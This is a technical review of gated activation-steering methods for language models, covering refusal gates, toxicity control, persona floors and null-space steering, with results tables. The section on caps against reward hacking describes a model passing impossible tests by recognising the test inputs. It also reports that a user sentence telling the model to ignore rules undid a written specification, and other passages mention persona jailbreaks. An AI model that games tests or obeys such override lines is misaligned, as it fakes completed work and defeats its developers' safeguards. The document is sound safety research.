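F1 gives equal weight to a misfire and a miss, and here it is calculated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 100 of each, a gate that catches 90 harmful prompts and misfires on 5 harmless ones scores 0.92. A stricter gate that catches 80 and never misfires scores 0.89, so the search picks the first gate. A developer whose traffic is almost all harmless would probably prefer the stricter one.

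Thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr.

A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then runs one more pass for each new token. CAST checks its condition only in the first pass. If the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector in every later pass. This saves computation, but a misfire affects the entire answer, and CAST has no later check to catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt.

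### Refusals with and without the gate

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions that they had not used in training. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: no gate | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: no gate | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
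| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

Without the gate, the refusal vector made six of the seven models refuse at least 80% of harmless instructions. With the gate, refusals of harmless instructions rose by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts remained.

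These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the gate fired. If the prompts that trigger it respond to the vector like any others, the firing rate is the increase in refusals with the gate divided by the increase without it. For Hermes 2 Pro, that gives 64.0/78.7, or 81%, on harmful prompts and 1.4/90.8, or 1.5%, on harmless ones. Across the seven models, the estimate for harmless prompts ranges from 0.3% to 7%. For harmful prompts, it is between 76% and 83% in six models, so the gate seems to miss about one harmful prompt in five. The estimate doesn't work for harmful prompts in Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused more of them with the gate than without it.

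The absolute refusal rates are less certain than the differences. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal", "violence" and "consequences". A harmful answer that mentions violence therefore counts as a refusal. They didn't score the quality of the answers to harmless prompts, although the gate can't have changed those answers when it didn't fire.

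The harmless test prompts, such as a request to name the continent Tunisia is in, were easy to tell from harmful ones. The gate had learned to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions like these, not from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for collateral damage, reuses the same Alpaca prompts as safe examples when it builds its CAST gate.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a similar contrast with a different gate. Steering without a detector blocked 86% of harmless prompts, while the gated version blocked 12%, the same as the unsteered model. The detector was trained on data from the same source as those prompts, which probably makes the gate look better than it is. A gate can't fix steering that works badly when it is applied. CAST also blocked only 12% of harmless prompts, but it barely reduced the success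 of attacks, and its steering made answers to harmful prompts incoherent.

### Restricting a model to one subject

A developer can reverse the comparison so the gate fires on everything except the target. Lee and colleagues used this to restrict models to a single subject, such as health. The restriction also blocked subjects missing from the training data, such as gambling and financial advice, because the gate only has to detect the permitted subject.

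When the comparison is reversed, the developer wants to change the model's behaviour on inputs that lack the concept, so failing to recognise a health question leads to a wrongful refusal. The method worked better for subjects whose prompts differ more in meaning from the rest. For instance, legal opinions were harder to isolate than hate speech.

Lee and colleagues also combined several conditions so that the model refused if any one was met. Each added condition can cause more false refusals. If five conditions each misfired on 2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they would misfire on almost 10%.

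### Clamping a feature that isn't firing

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder, the tool introduced in the first section, comes with its own gate. The encoder computes the feature's value with a small detector, in the simplest design

f = max(0, w·h + b)

where w is a direction and b sets the threshold. The developer then edits the activation along a different direction, d. The directions w and d do the same jobs as the condition and behaviour vectors in CAST, except that the autoencoder learns both without labelled examples. Developers don't always have to train one themselves. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

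As the first section showed, clamping a silent feature to zero changes nothing if the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction doesn't replace the original activation, h. A developer who runs the whole autoencoder therefore has to encode h, clamp the feature, decode, and add back the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the reconstruction without the clamp.

Suppose h is (10, 4) and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (9.5, 4.2), so e is (0.5, −0.2). If the feature's value is already 0, clamping it to zero leaves the reconstruction at (9.5, 4.2), and adding e restores (10, 4). If the feature has a value of 3 and its direction is (0, 1), clamping it to zero gives (9.5, 1.2), and adding e gives (10, 1).

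The last result is h − 3d, which is the direct edit from the first section and needs no decoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines ablation this way for an image encoder and notes that this ablation has no strength to tune.

Adding d to the activations, as in the steering Duan studied, is additive steering, which lacks the built-in gate.

How well a clamp spares ordinary inputs depends on how well the encoder detects the concept. *AxBench*, a benchmark that used Gemma-2-2B and 9B, found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either detecting concepts or steering. A direction made by subtracting averages was among the best detectors, and a plain prompt steered best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of this in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that the benchmark underestimated autoencoders and that they can outperform simple baselines.

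### A case study with regular expressions

In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues worked with the research group Tilde on a problem that the company Benchify already had. Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which are programs that feed many generated inputs to software to find bugs. The model kept using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and tests that used them were more likely to report bugs that didn't exist. Benchify wanted the model to use ordinary string functions instead.

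According to Marks, the company had already tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the answers. The instructions were long, and changing them to prevent regular expressions made the model break other rules. Karvonen and colleagues used autoencoder features to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. They compared this with detection and steering along directions from supervised probes, trained on examples they had assembled themselves. The features worked better than these baselines and had fewer side effects.

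Marks thought this might be the first time sparse autoencoders had solved a problem that came up in practice. Marks had expected a well-written prompt to be more precise than steering, so the small side effects were a surprise. The commenter mentioned in the first section pointed out that the gate explains at least some of the difference.

The comparison with probes is less certain. Marks gave about a 30% chance that the researchers had simply been unlucky with their probe data, and guessed that someone skilled at generating examples could train probes that beat the features.

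A commenter also asked why anyone needed to edit activations, since a program can easily find regular expressions in code and Benchify could discard tests that contain them and ask the model again. Like a perfect gate, this filter leaves every acceptable answer unchanged. Karvonen replied that it was a strong baseline that the team hadn't considered. The filter would probably have to discard whole blocks of code instead of single lines, because the model has often committed to a regular expression well before writing it.

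Filtering takes more attempts as the number of rules grows. If there is one rule and the model breaks it in 10% of its answers, the model needs 1.11 attempts on average to produce an acceptable answer. With 20 such rules, broken independently, it needs 1/0.9²⁰, or 8.2. If steering cut each rate to 1%, the average would fall to 1.2. Filtering is simpler and probably safer for one rule that a text search can check. Gated steering makes more sense when there are many rules, or when no simple program can recognise a violation.

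Benchify had not put the method into production, and its demonstration ran on slower software than companies normally use to serve models. The demonstration covered one task, so it shows that a gated clamp can beat a prompt but not how often it will.

### A separate strength for each token

CAST makes one decision for a whole answer. With Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, or DSAS, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) replace that decision with a strength between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer:

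g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

The detector is a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose output, g, serves as the probability that the token is undesirable. The developer multiplies the steering change by g, so a token with g = 0.1 gets a tenth of the change.

To reduce toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained a gate on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. With so few examples and thousands of numbers in each activation, a classifier could separate the two sets by chance, so they first reduced each activation to five principal components. They trained on the average activation of each sentence because nobody had labelled which tokens made a sentence toxic. At run time, though, the classifier scores single tokens, which vary more than averages do.

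A small demonstration used bananas in place of toxic content. The unwanted set contained sentences about bananas, and the control set contained sentences of the same form about other things. For example, "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" was matched with a sentence about the domestic cat. Matching the sentences this closely trains the gate to respond to the concept rather than to sentence structure.

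Without a gate, steering away from bananas turned the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest into a passage about programming. With DSAS as the gate, the story continued normally even at twice the steering strength. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model avoided the word, but one version still drifted into text about files and variables.

In their main comparison, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues allowed each method to raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by up to 5% and lower MMLU scores by up to 3%. They reported the lowest toxicity each method reached within those limits on prompts written to provoke it.

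| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Added vector, no gate | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Added vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

DSAS did best in all three models when it controlled a plain added vector, but its lead over CAST depends on which edit it controls. In Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST beat the four other versions of DSAS, which reached 12.8% to 14.8%.

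In Gemma 2 2B, CAST hardly reduced toxicity and did much worse than steering without a gate. It also had little effect on ordinary text, with perplexity and an MMLU score almost identical to the unsteered model's. The gate probably rarely fired on any input. Tests on ordinary inputs alone would not have revealed this problem.

DSAS has the opposite weakness. If the classifier can't recognise the concept, its output hovers around 0.5 and every token gets about half the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this partly as an advantage, because the method falls back to ordinary steering. But inputs that lack the concept lose their protection, and nothing shows that the gate has failed. A developer can guard against this by leaving out layers where the classifier does badly on held-out examples. In the banana test, the researchers left out layers where its accuracy was below 75%.

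The additional computation is small. Generation was 2% to 6% slower than with ungated steering.

### Choosing which numbers to change

Even when steering is justified, the full vector may change parts of the activation unrelated to the concept. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) address this in *GAPS* (Gated Activation steering via Posterior and Separability), which adds two tests for each of the thousands of entries in an activation.

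The separability test runs once, before deployment. For each entry, it estimates the probability that a random undesirable example has a higher value than a random desirable one. A result of 0.5 means that the entry carries no information about the concept. GAPS keeps the entry only if the result differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the result must fall outside about 0.39 to 0.61. With 5,000 of each, as in the toxicity experiments, the range narrows to about 0.46 to 0.54. The test checks whether a difference is real, not how large it is, so with enough data it also keeps entries only weakly connected to the concept.

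GAPS runs the posterior test at every step of generation. It models each entry's values as one bell curve for undesirable examples and another for desirable ones, and changes the entry only if its current value is more likely under the undesirable curve. If the undesirable curve has an average of 2, the desirable curve has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the dividing line is at 1. GAPS would not change an entry at 0.4, because that value is more likely under the desirable curve.

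By itself, the posterior test wouldn't protect clean text. In this example, 16% of desirable values lie above 1 by chance, and with thousands of entries, hundreds could pass the test on any token. GAPS therefore keeps the token's gate as well. The full edit is

h′ = h + s·g(h)·(m ⊙ v)

Here g(h) comes from CAST or DSAS, m is a list with a 1 for each entry that passes both tests and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If g(h) is zero, nothing changes.

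Fereidouni and colleagues tested two tasks, reducing toxicity and removing seven everyday concepts such as clouds and balloons. Their limits on lost capability were almost the same as those in the DSAS comparison. For concept removal, the table shows how often the concept still appeared, as a percentage of the rate without steering.

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept left, Gemma-3 4B | Concept left, Qwen-3 1.7B |
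|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.1% | 2.1% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.5% | 4.1% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5% | 2.3% | 53% | 59% |

GAPS improved both gates, CAST and DSAS, in both models and on both tasks, and the posterior test accounted for most of the gain. The two gates performed about equally without it. But this version of CAST checks its condition at every step, whereas Lee and colleagues' original checks only the prompt, so the table is weak evidence of how the original performs.

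The 0.5% figure is probably a little optimistic, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cut-off of seven standard deviations on the same model and task. Other cut-offs from five to nine gave between 0.4% and 0.7%, so the choice made little difference. DSAS with GAPS also used more of its perplexity allowance than DSAS alone (16.5 against 15.8).

The posterior test assumes that desirable and undesirable text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects mostly harmless text could lower the assumed share of undesirable text, which would make the test more cautious about intervening, but they didn't try it.

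### Borderline inputs

A hard gate, such as CAST's, and a graded gate, such as DSAS's, treat clear cases similarly but borderline ones quite differently. In an invented example, a detector scores each input, with zero as the dividing line, and the full edit moves the activation by 6. The hard gate fires above zero, and the graded gate uses the logistic formula.

| Input | Detector score | Moved by hard gate | Moved by graded gate |
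|---|---|---|---|
| Banana bread recipe | −4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | −0.1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| The same question, reworded | +0.1 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Request for a bomb recipe | +4 | 6 | 5.9 |

With the hard gate, a trivial change in the wording of the programming question triggers the full edit instead of a normal answer, and in CAST the edit then lasts for the whole answer. The user gets an abrupt refusal for no apparent reason. The graded gate treats both wordings almost alike, but gives each half an edit. If the behaviour is either on or off, half an edit may do nothing, or it may produce a hesitant answer that is neither a refusal nor much help. The graded gate would also only half block a harmful request near the threshold.

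The recipe matters more for ordinary traffic. The hard gate leaves it unchanged, while the graded gate moves it by 0.1 at every token. That is probably harmless at this strength, but developers often raise the overall strength when they add a graded gate. For one steering method in Gemma 2 2B, a strength of 1 would be normal without the gate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues estimated that about 2.8 was right with it, and they tested strengths up to 10, at which the recipe would move by 1.1.

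The two kinds of failure also need different tests. A developer can log each time a hard gate fires and read a sample of those requests, knowing that all the others were unaffected. A graded gate is always slightly on, so a log can't separate affected requests from unaffected ones. The developer has to compare steered and unsteered answers to see whether the small edits together make a difference.

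Some gates are exactly zero below a threshold and then rise gradually. Clamping an autoencoder feature to zero works this way, since the edit is zero when the feature is inactive and grows with the feature's value. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried a version of DSAS that replaces the logistic formula with max(0, θ·h + b). They trained the gate and the edit together, with a penalty for any change to the activations of control sentences. This version reduced toxicity to 5.2% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 12.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A logistic version trained the same way reached 6.1%, 0.9% and 14.8%, so the gate with an exact zero gave lower toxicity in both Qwen models and higher toxicity in Gemma. With such a gate, a small detector error near the threshold causes only a small edit, and inputs below the threshold are unchanged.

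## Limiting the change on ordinary inputs

Setting a cap or floor on an activation's projection works much like a gate that is exactly zero on one side of its threshold, but it needs no separate classifier because the projection itself determines whether the edit applies. A developer can also protect ordinary inputs by steering only in response to directions those inputs hardly use, or by training the model or the steering vector so that ordinary answers change less.

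### A floor that keeps a model in character

Chat models sometimes drift out of their usual helpful character, especially when a user is emotionally vulnerable or presses the model about its own consciousness. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures this drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and again as itself. They then subtracted the average activation over the role-played answers from the average over the normal ones. A high projection onto the resulting direction, the "Assistant Axis", means that the model is in its usual character rather than playing another.

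To stop the projection from falling too far, they replace each activation with

h′ = h − min(p − τ, 0)·v

where v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the threshold. If p is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays as it was. If p is below τ, the minimum is p − τ, so the edit adds (τ − p)·v and raises the projection to exactly τ. Together, the two cases give p′ = max(p, τ), which is the floor from the first section. Lu and colleagues call the method "activation capping", so a developer should copy the formula and not go by the name. A true cap along this axis would hold the model back from its usual character.

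To choose the floor τ, they measured the projections of 912,000 responses, some in the model's normal character and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. The floor had to act at several layers to have a useful effect. The best settings applied it at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

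With these settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Scores barely changed on four capability tests: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected the floor might weaken a model's softer skills.

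The 60% is a relative cut. Without the floor, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work with it. Lu and colleagues chose the settings based on these same tests, so the trade-off would probably look slightly worse on new prompts.

### How much ordinary text the floor changes

The 25th-percentile threshold comes from a sample full of role-play, whereas most users talk to the model in its normal character, so the share of ordinary responses it changes may not be a quarter. Lu and colleagues report that the average projection of normal Assistant responses is close to the threshold. If those projections spread evenly around their average, the floor raises about half of them.

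That share is an inference, because Lu and colleagues didn't report how many normal activations the floor changed. The table shows what different floors would do if normal projections followed a bell curve. Distances are in standard deviations.

| Floor's distance below the normal average | Share of normal activations raised | Average movement, counting unchanged activations as zero |
|---|---|---|
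| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

Ablation to the baseline would move the same activations by 0.8 on average. A floor at the normal average therefore moves them half as far as ablation does, and a thousand times as far as a floor three standard deviations lower.

The position of the threshold is also puzzling, because Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant lies near one extreme of the axis. Its average should therefore be near the top of the sample, not at the 25th percentile. Counting percentiles down from the Assistant's end would resolve this, but the floor would then raise the projections of about three quarters of the calibration sample. Developers can avoid the question by setting the threshold from the projections of their own ordinary traffic instead of copying the percentile.

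The capability tests suggest that this movement does little harm, at least on the kinds of task they contain. Most of those tasks are short and well defined, and Lu and colleagues found that such requests keep a model in its usual character anyway. None of the four tests measures fiction or role-play. Requests for a particular authorial voice lower the projection, so the floor works against a harmless request such as one for a more ironic short story.

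A low projection isn't a reliable sign of danger either. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon give harmful answers more often. Across all the roles, the correlation between the projection in one turn and the rate of harmful answers in the next was 0.39 to 0.52, with harm more common at low projections. There is encouraging evidence from a single replayed conversation in which, with the floor applied, Qwen still took on the role of an information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

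### When the projection recovers and the behaviour doesn't

A floor guarantees a minimum projection at the layers where it acts, but not the behaviour the developer wants. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the floor did not produce that behaviour. They studied drift in 57 real sessions, mostly of programming, that volunteers had recorded with AI coding agents. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and had another model score from 0 to 3 how much the reply sounded like the usual assistant. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. They tested one long session on 23 models, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

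They then steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues had published. They added a vector at layer 32, scaled to close 0%, 50%, 100% or 150% of the gap between the drifted projection and a fresh conversation's. The projection recovered as intended, but the behaviour score ended 0.24 points lower than without steering.

This doesn't refute the floor. Ding and colleagues added a constant vector at a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had found that they needed to act on several. Ding and colleagues also tested only four strengths and didn't check whether the steered text stayed fluent. The behaviours differ too, since admitting to a favourite language is very different from helping with insider trading. But the result does show that a developer can't confirm that an intervention worked by looking at the projection it was built to change.

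A floor calibrated on single answers could act more often in ordinary use than its calibration implies. Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations of up to 15 turns stayed close to the Assistant's end of the axis, but the projection had fallen in the long coding session that Ding and colleagues used for steering. The floor could therefore act throughout hours of ordinary programming work.

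### Caps against reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They used programming tasks with tests deliberately corrupted so that no honest solution could pass, and the original versions to check the model's capability. The model worked as an agent for up to 120 turns, running code and editing files.

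Meek and colleagues built the direction from two vectors, one for sentences where the model planned a hack and one for sentences where it declined to hack, each measured against the rest of the same session. They scaled both to length one and subtracted the second from the first. Subtracting ordinary reasoning from reasoning about a hack would have been simpler, but such reasoning tends to occur when the model is about to finish, so the resulting vector would also have represented finishing.

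This removes what the two vectors share. For two vectors a and b of length one,

(a − b)·(a + b) = a·a − b·b = 1 − 1 = 0

so the difference is perpendicular to their sum, which points along the common part. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.35, and the common part did seem to concern wrapping up a piece of reasoning and taking an action.

Meek and colleagues chose a cap after watching the projection during sessions. Its highest value over the last stretch of reasoning predicted a hack better than its average did, which suggests brief spikes rather than a steady rise. A cap limits the spikes and leaves lower values unchanged. They applied it at layer 35 to the model's reasoning tokens and compared it with subtracting the same direction.

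They also trained "optimised" vectors directly, using 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack, each paired with six honest alternatives, such as deciding to submit its best attempt. Training made the honest sentences more likely and the hacking sentence less likely. It stopped on each sentence once the loss was low enough, so that a few examples couldn't push the vector into producing nonsense. They trained one vector for addition and another for use with a cap.

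The table shows a selection of the results. "Hacked" refers to the impossible tasks and "solved" to the original ones.

| Intervention | Hacked | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Subtract 4 | 2% | 70% |
| Subtract 6 | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 63% |
| Optimised vector, add 12 | 0% | 77% |
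| Optimised vector, add 16 | 0% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, add 20 | 0% | 72% |
| Written specification in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Caps at −8 or lower reduced hacking to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of tasks solved. But the best result came from adding an optimised vector to every reasoning token, which eliminated hacking while the model solved 82% of the original tasks. This is evidence that addition does not always reduce capability.

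The 82% result is weaker evidence that addition improves capability. Each figure comes from 60 runs (30 tasks, twice each), and the 90% confidence intervals for 82% and 75% overlap heavily (72–88% and 65–83%). The neighbouring strengths of 12 and 20 gave 77% and 72%, so the 82% is probably partly luck. With so few runs, a real loss of ten points could also go unnoticed. The original tasks are all programming problems, so they don't show how the vector would affect a recipe or a letter of complaint.

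A cap does not necessarily do less harm to performance on ordinary inputs. With a cap and an optimised vector, the model solved 63% to 70% of the original tasks, depending on the threshold, compared with 72% to 82% with the vector trained for addition.

A specification in the prompt that told the model never to game the tests did about as well as the caps. But most of that benefit disappeared when Meek and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. They also built a vector from the moments when the model cited the specification in its reasoning, and used it with a floor. This worked less well, leaving hacking at 10% to 22%.

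### Measuring the push

Meek and colleagues compared their interventions by how far they pushed activations relative to normal variation:

push = |c|·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here c is the distance moved along the direction v, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much activations vary in every direction. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Changing either number by 5 gives a push of 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second, so the second change is much more likely to produce an activation that the later layers have never received.

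Averaging the push over all tokens, with untouched tokens counted as zero, lets a developer compare caps with additions. The developer can compute this average from stored activations before generating any text, but it doesn't measure whether the answers get worse. It also depends on the reference sample. Meek and colleagues computed Σ from sessions in which the model had hacked, but a developer concerned about ordinary requests should compute it from ordinary requests.

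### Thresholds in a new domain

The directions carried over from programming to other subjects, but the thresholds and strengths didn't. Meek and colleagues tested them on everyday written tasks where the model could game a stated scoring rule. The projections were distributed differently on these tasks, so the researchers set aside 91 of the 400 prompts to choose new thresholds and strengths. They also trained new optimised vectors on shorter honest sentences, because the new tasks didn't involve submitting anything.

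| Intervention on written tasks | Hacked | Degenerate output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Original direction, subtract 24 | 28% | 1% |
| New optimised vector, cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| New optimised vector, cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| New optimised vector, add 24 | 12% | 6% |
| New optimised vector, add 28 | 6% | 11% |

Adding the optimised vector was again the most effective, but this time broken output rose from 4% to 11% at the highest strength. The apparent lack of side effects in the programming tasks was therefore specific to that setting. A deployed chatbot handles both kinds of request, so a single fixed threshold could be too strict for one and too loose for the other.

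In a small experiment, Meek and colleagues tested the hacking direction on fiction writing, where hacking is impossible. The model wrote stories whose protagonist must answer an awkward question, such as whether a stereo broke before it was posted or on the way. Without steering, the protagonist lied in about 33% of stories. Adding 16 units of the direction raised this to 56%, and subtracting 16 lowered it to 27%. Subtracting the direction, as a developer would, changed the plots only a little overall. But in the scenario about an exaggerated CV, subtracting it raised lying from 70% to 90%, though that scenario had only 20 stories at each strength.

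### Steering through directions that ordinary inputs don't use

A cap still acts along one direction, and ordinary inputs vary along it too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, look for directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary at all, and let only those directions trigger the edit. Their aim is to make a model refuse jailbreaks. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on many benign prompts, record the activation at the last token of each, and put these side by side as the columns of a matrix H.
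2. Compute C = H·Hᵀ. For any direction x of length one, xᵀCx is the sum of the squared projections of the benign activations onto x. If the sum is close to zero, benign prompts hardly use that direction.
3. Split C into its eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each is the sum from step 2. Keep the directions whose eigenvalues are zero, which make up the "null space" of the benign activations. In practice, Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero.
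4. Build the matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation lying in those directions. For the benign prompts, P·h is close to zero.
5. Fit a second matrix M so that M·P·h comes as close as possible to the refusal vector r for a set of harmful prompts, with a penalty on large values to avoid overfitting.
6. At run time, replace h with h + λ·M·P·h, where λ is the steering strength.

On a benign prompt from the sample, P·h is nearly zero, so the edit is also nearly zero, whatever M contains. On a harmful prompt, the edit is roughly λ·r, as in ordinary additive steering.

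The two matrices hide a simpler operation. Every harmful prompt has the same target, r, so the fitted product M·P always reduces to r·wᵀ for some list of numbers w. The edit is then

h′ = h + λ·(w·h)·r

This is addition with a strength that depends on the input. The number w·h acts as a built-in linear detector, and the method forces it to be almost zero on the benign sample and close to 1 on the harmful one.

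The method also deals with the baseline problem that affects plain ablation. Unlike the usual covariance, C is computed without subtracting the average activation, so the component that all benign activations share counts as a direction they use, and the method excludes it. Centered Ablation removes only that shared direction from its vector, whereas Sheng and colleagues remove every direction that benign prompts use appreciably.

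### What the null-space guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to inputs whose activations stay within the directions that the benign sample used. As a toy example, suppose activations have three numbers and the third is always 0 in the benign sample. Harmful prompts have a third number of 4, so the fit gives w = (0, 0, 0.25). With λ = 1, the edits are:

| Input | Activation | w·h | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
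| Benign, like the sample | (10, 1, 0) | 0 | None |
| Harmful | (10, 2, 4) | 1 | Adds r |
| Benign, of a kind missing from the sample | (9, 1, 2) | 0.5 | Adds half of r |
| Benign, of another missing kind | (9, 1, −2) | −0.5 | Subtracts half of r |

The third input might be a request in a language that the developer forgot to include. It gets half a refusal vector because the fit didn't constrain w·h to be zero for that language. The last input gets an edit that makes refusal less likely, since w·h can be negative and the formula has no lower limit. The model would therefore be more likely to answer a harmful request that scored below zero. A developer could prevent this by replacing w·h with max(0, w·h), which would also remove the edit for about half of any stray scores.

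The size of the sample matters as well as its variety. A thousand prompts can span at most a thousand directions, so in a 4,000-dimensional space at least 3,000 directions would look unused because the sample was small, and new benign prompts would use some of them. With a very large sample, hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the developer has to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as unused. A higher threshold keeps more directions, which gives the fit more ways to recognise harmful prompts but also lets more of each ordinary activation through, and raising λ increases the effect of whatever gets through.

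The sample also contains only activations from the last token of each prompt. If the developer edits answer tokens too, the sample must include activations from benign answer tokens, for the same reason that the baseline has to come from the tokens being edited.

The method worked very well on the inputs that Sheng and colleagues tested. The table compares it with adding the refusal vector to every input.

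| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: unsteered | Jailbreaks resisted: AlphaSteer | GSM8K: unsteered | GSM8K: refusal vector on every input | GSM8K: AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 92% | 81% | 65% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 97% | 96% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 79% |

On everyday instructions, a judge preferred AlphaSteer's answers to the unsteered ones 48% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. AlphaSteer refused only slightly more benign prompts that resemble harmful ones than the unsteered models did. It still changed activations on benign prompts, but far less than on harmful ones.

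CAST, the gated method from the previous section, scored zero on both mathematics tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its gate misclassified the problems as harmful prompts. AlphaSteer avoided that failure, but its detector could make the same kind of mistake on any type of request missing from its benign sample. Sheng and colleagues also say they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on larger models or models trained to reason at length.

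### Training the model to ignore the vector

All these designs limit how far activations move, in the hope that answers will then stay the same. A developer can also train for unchanged answers directly. KL-then-steer, an early method of this kind introduced by Stickland and colleagues in 2024, first trains the model on benign prompts with the steering vector switched on. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this model's next-token probabilities and those of the original, unsteered model. Li and Kasneci used the same sum to measure lost refusal, but they took it over a short list of refusal words, whereas KL-then-steer takes it over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. The developer then deploys the trained model with steering on. In effect, the weights learn to cancel the vector on benign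 prompts, but the vector should still affect responses to harmful prompts, which are not used in this training.

The training improves on a null-space constraint by targeting the answers users see instead of the distance activations move. But it makes steering much less convenient, because the developer has to retrain the model for each vector. The new weights also remain when steering is off, so the unsteered model needs testing too. The protection covers only prompts similar to those in training, and the model might also learn to cancel the vector on some harmful prompts.

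### Training the vector to act only on the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the steering vector and leave the model unchanged. The vector acts on only a few tokens of the prompt and never on the answer. It can still influence the answer because the model stores intermediate results for each prompt token and uses them to generate each new token. The vector changes those stored results once, whereas ordinary steering acts on every new token of the answer.

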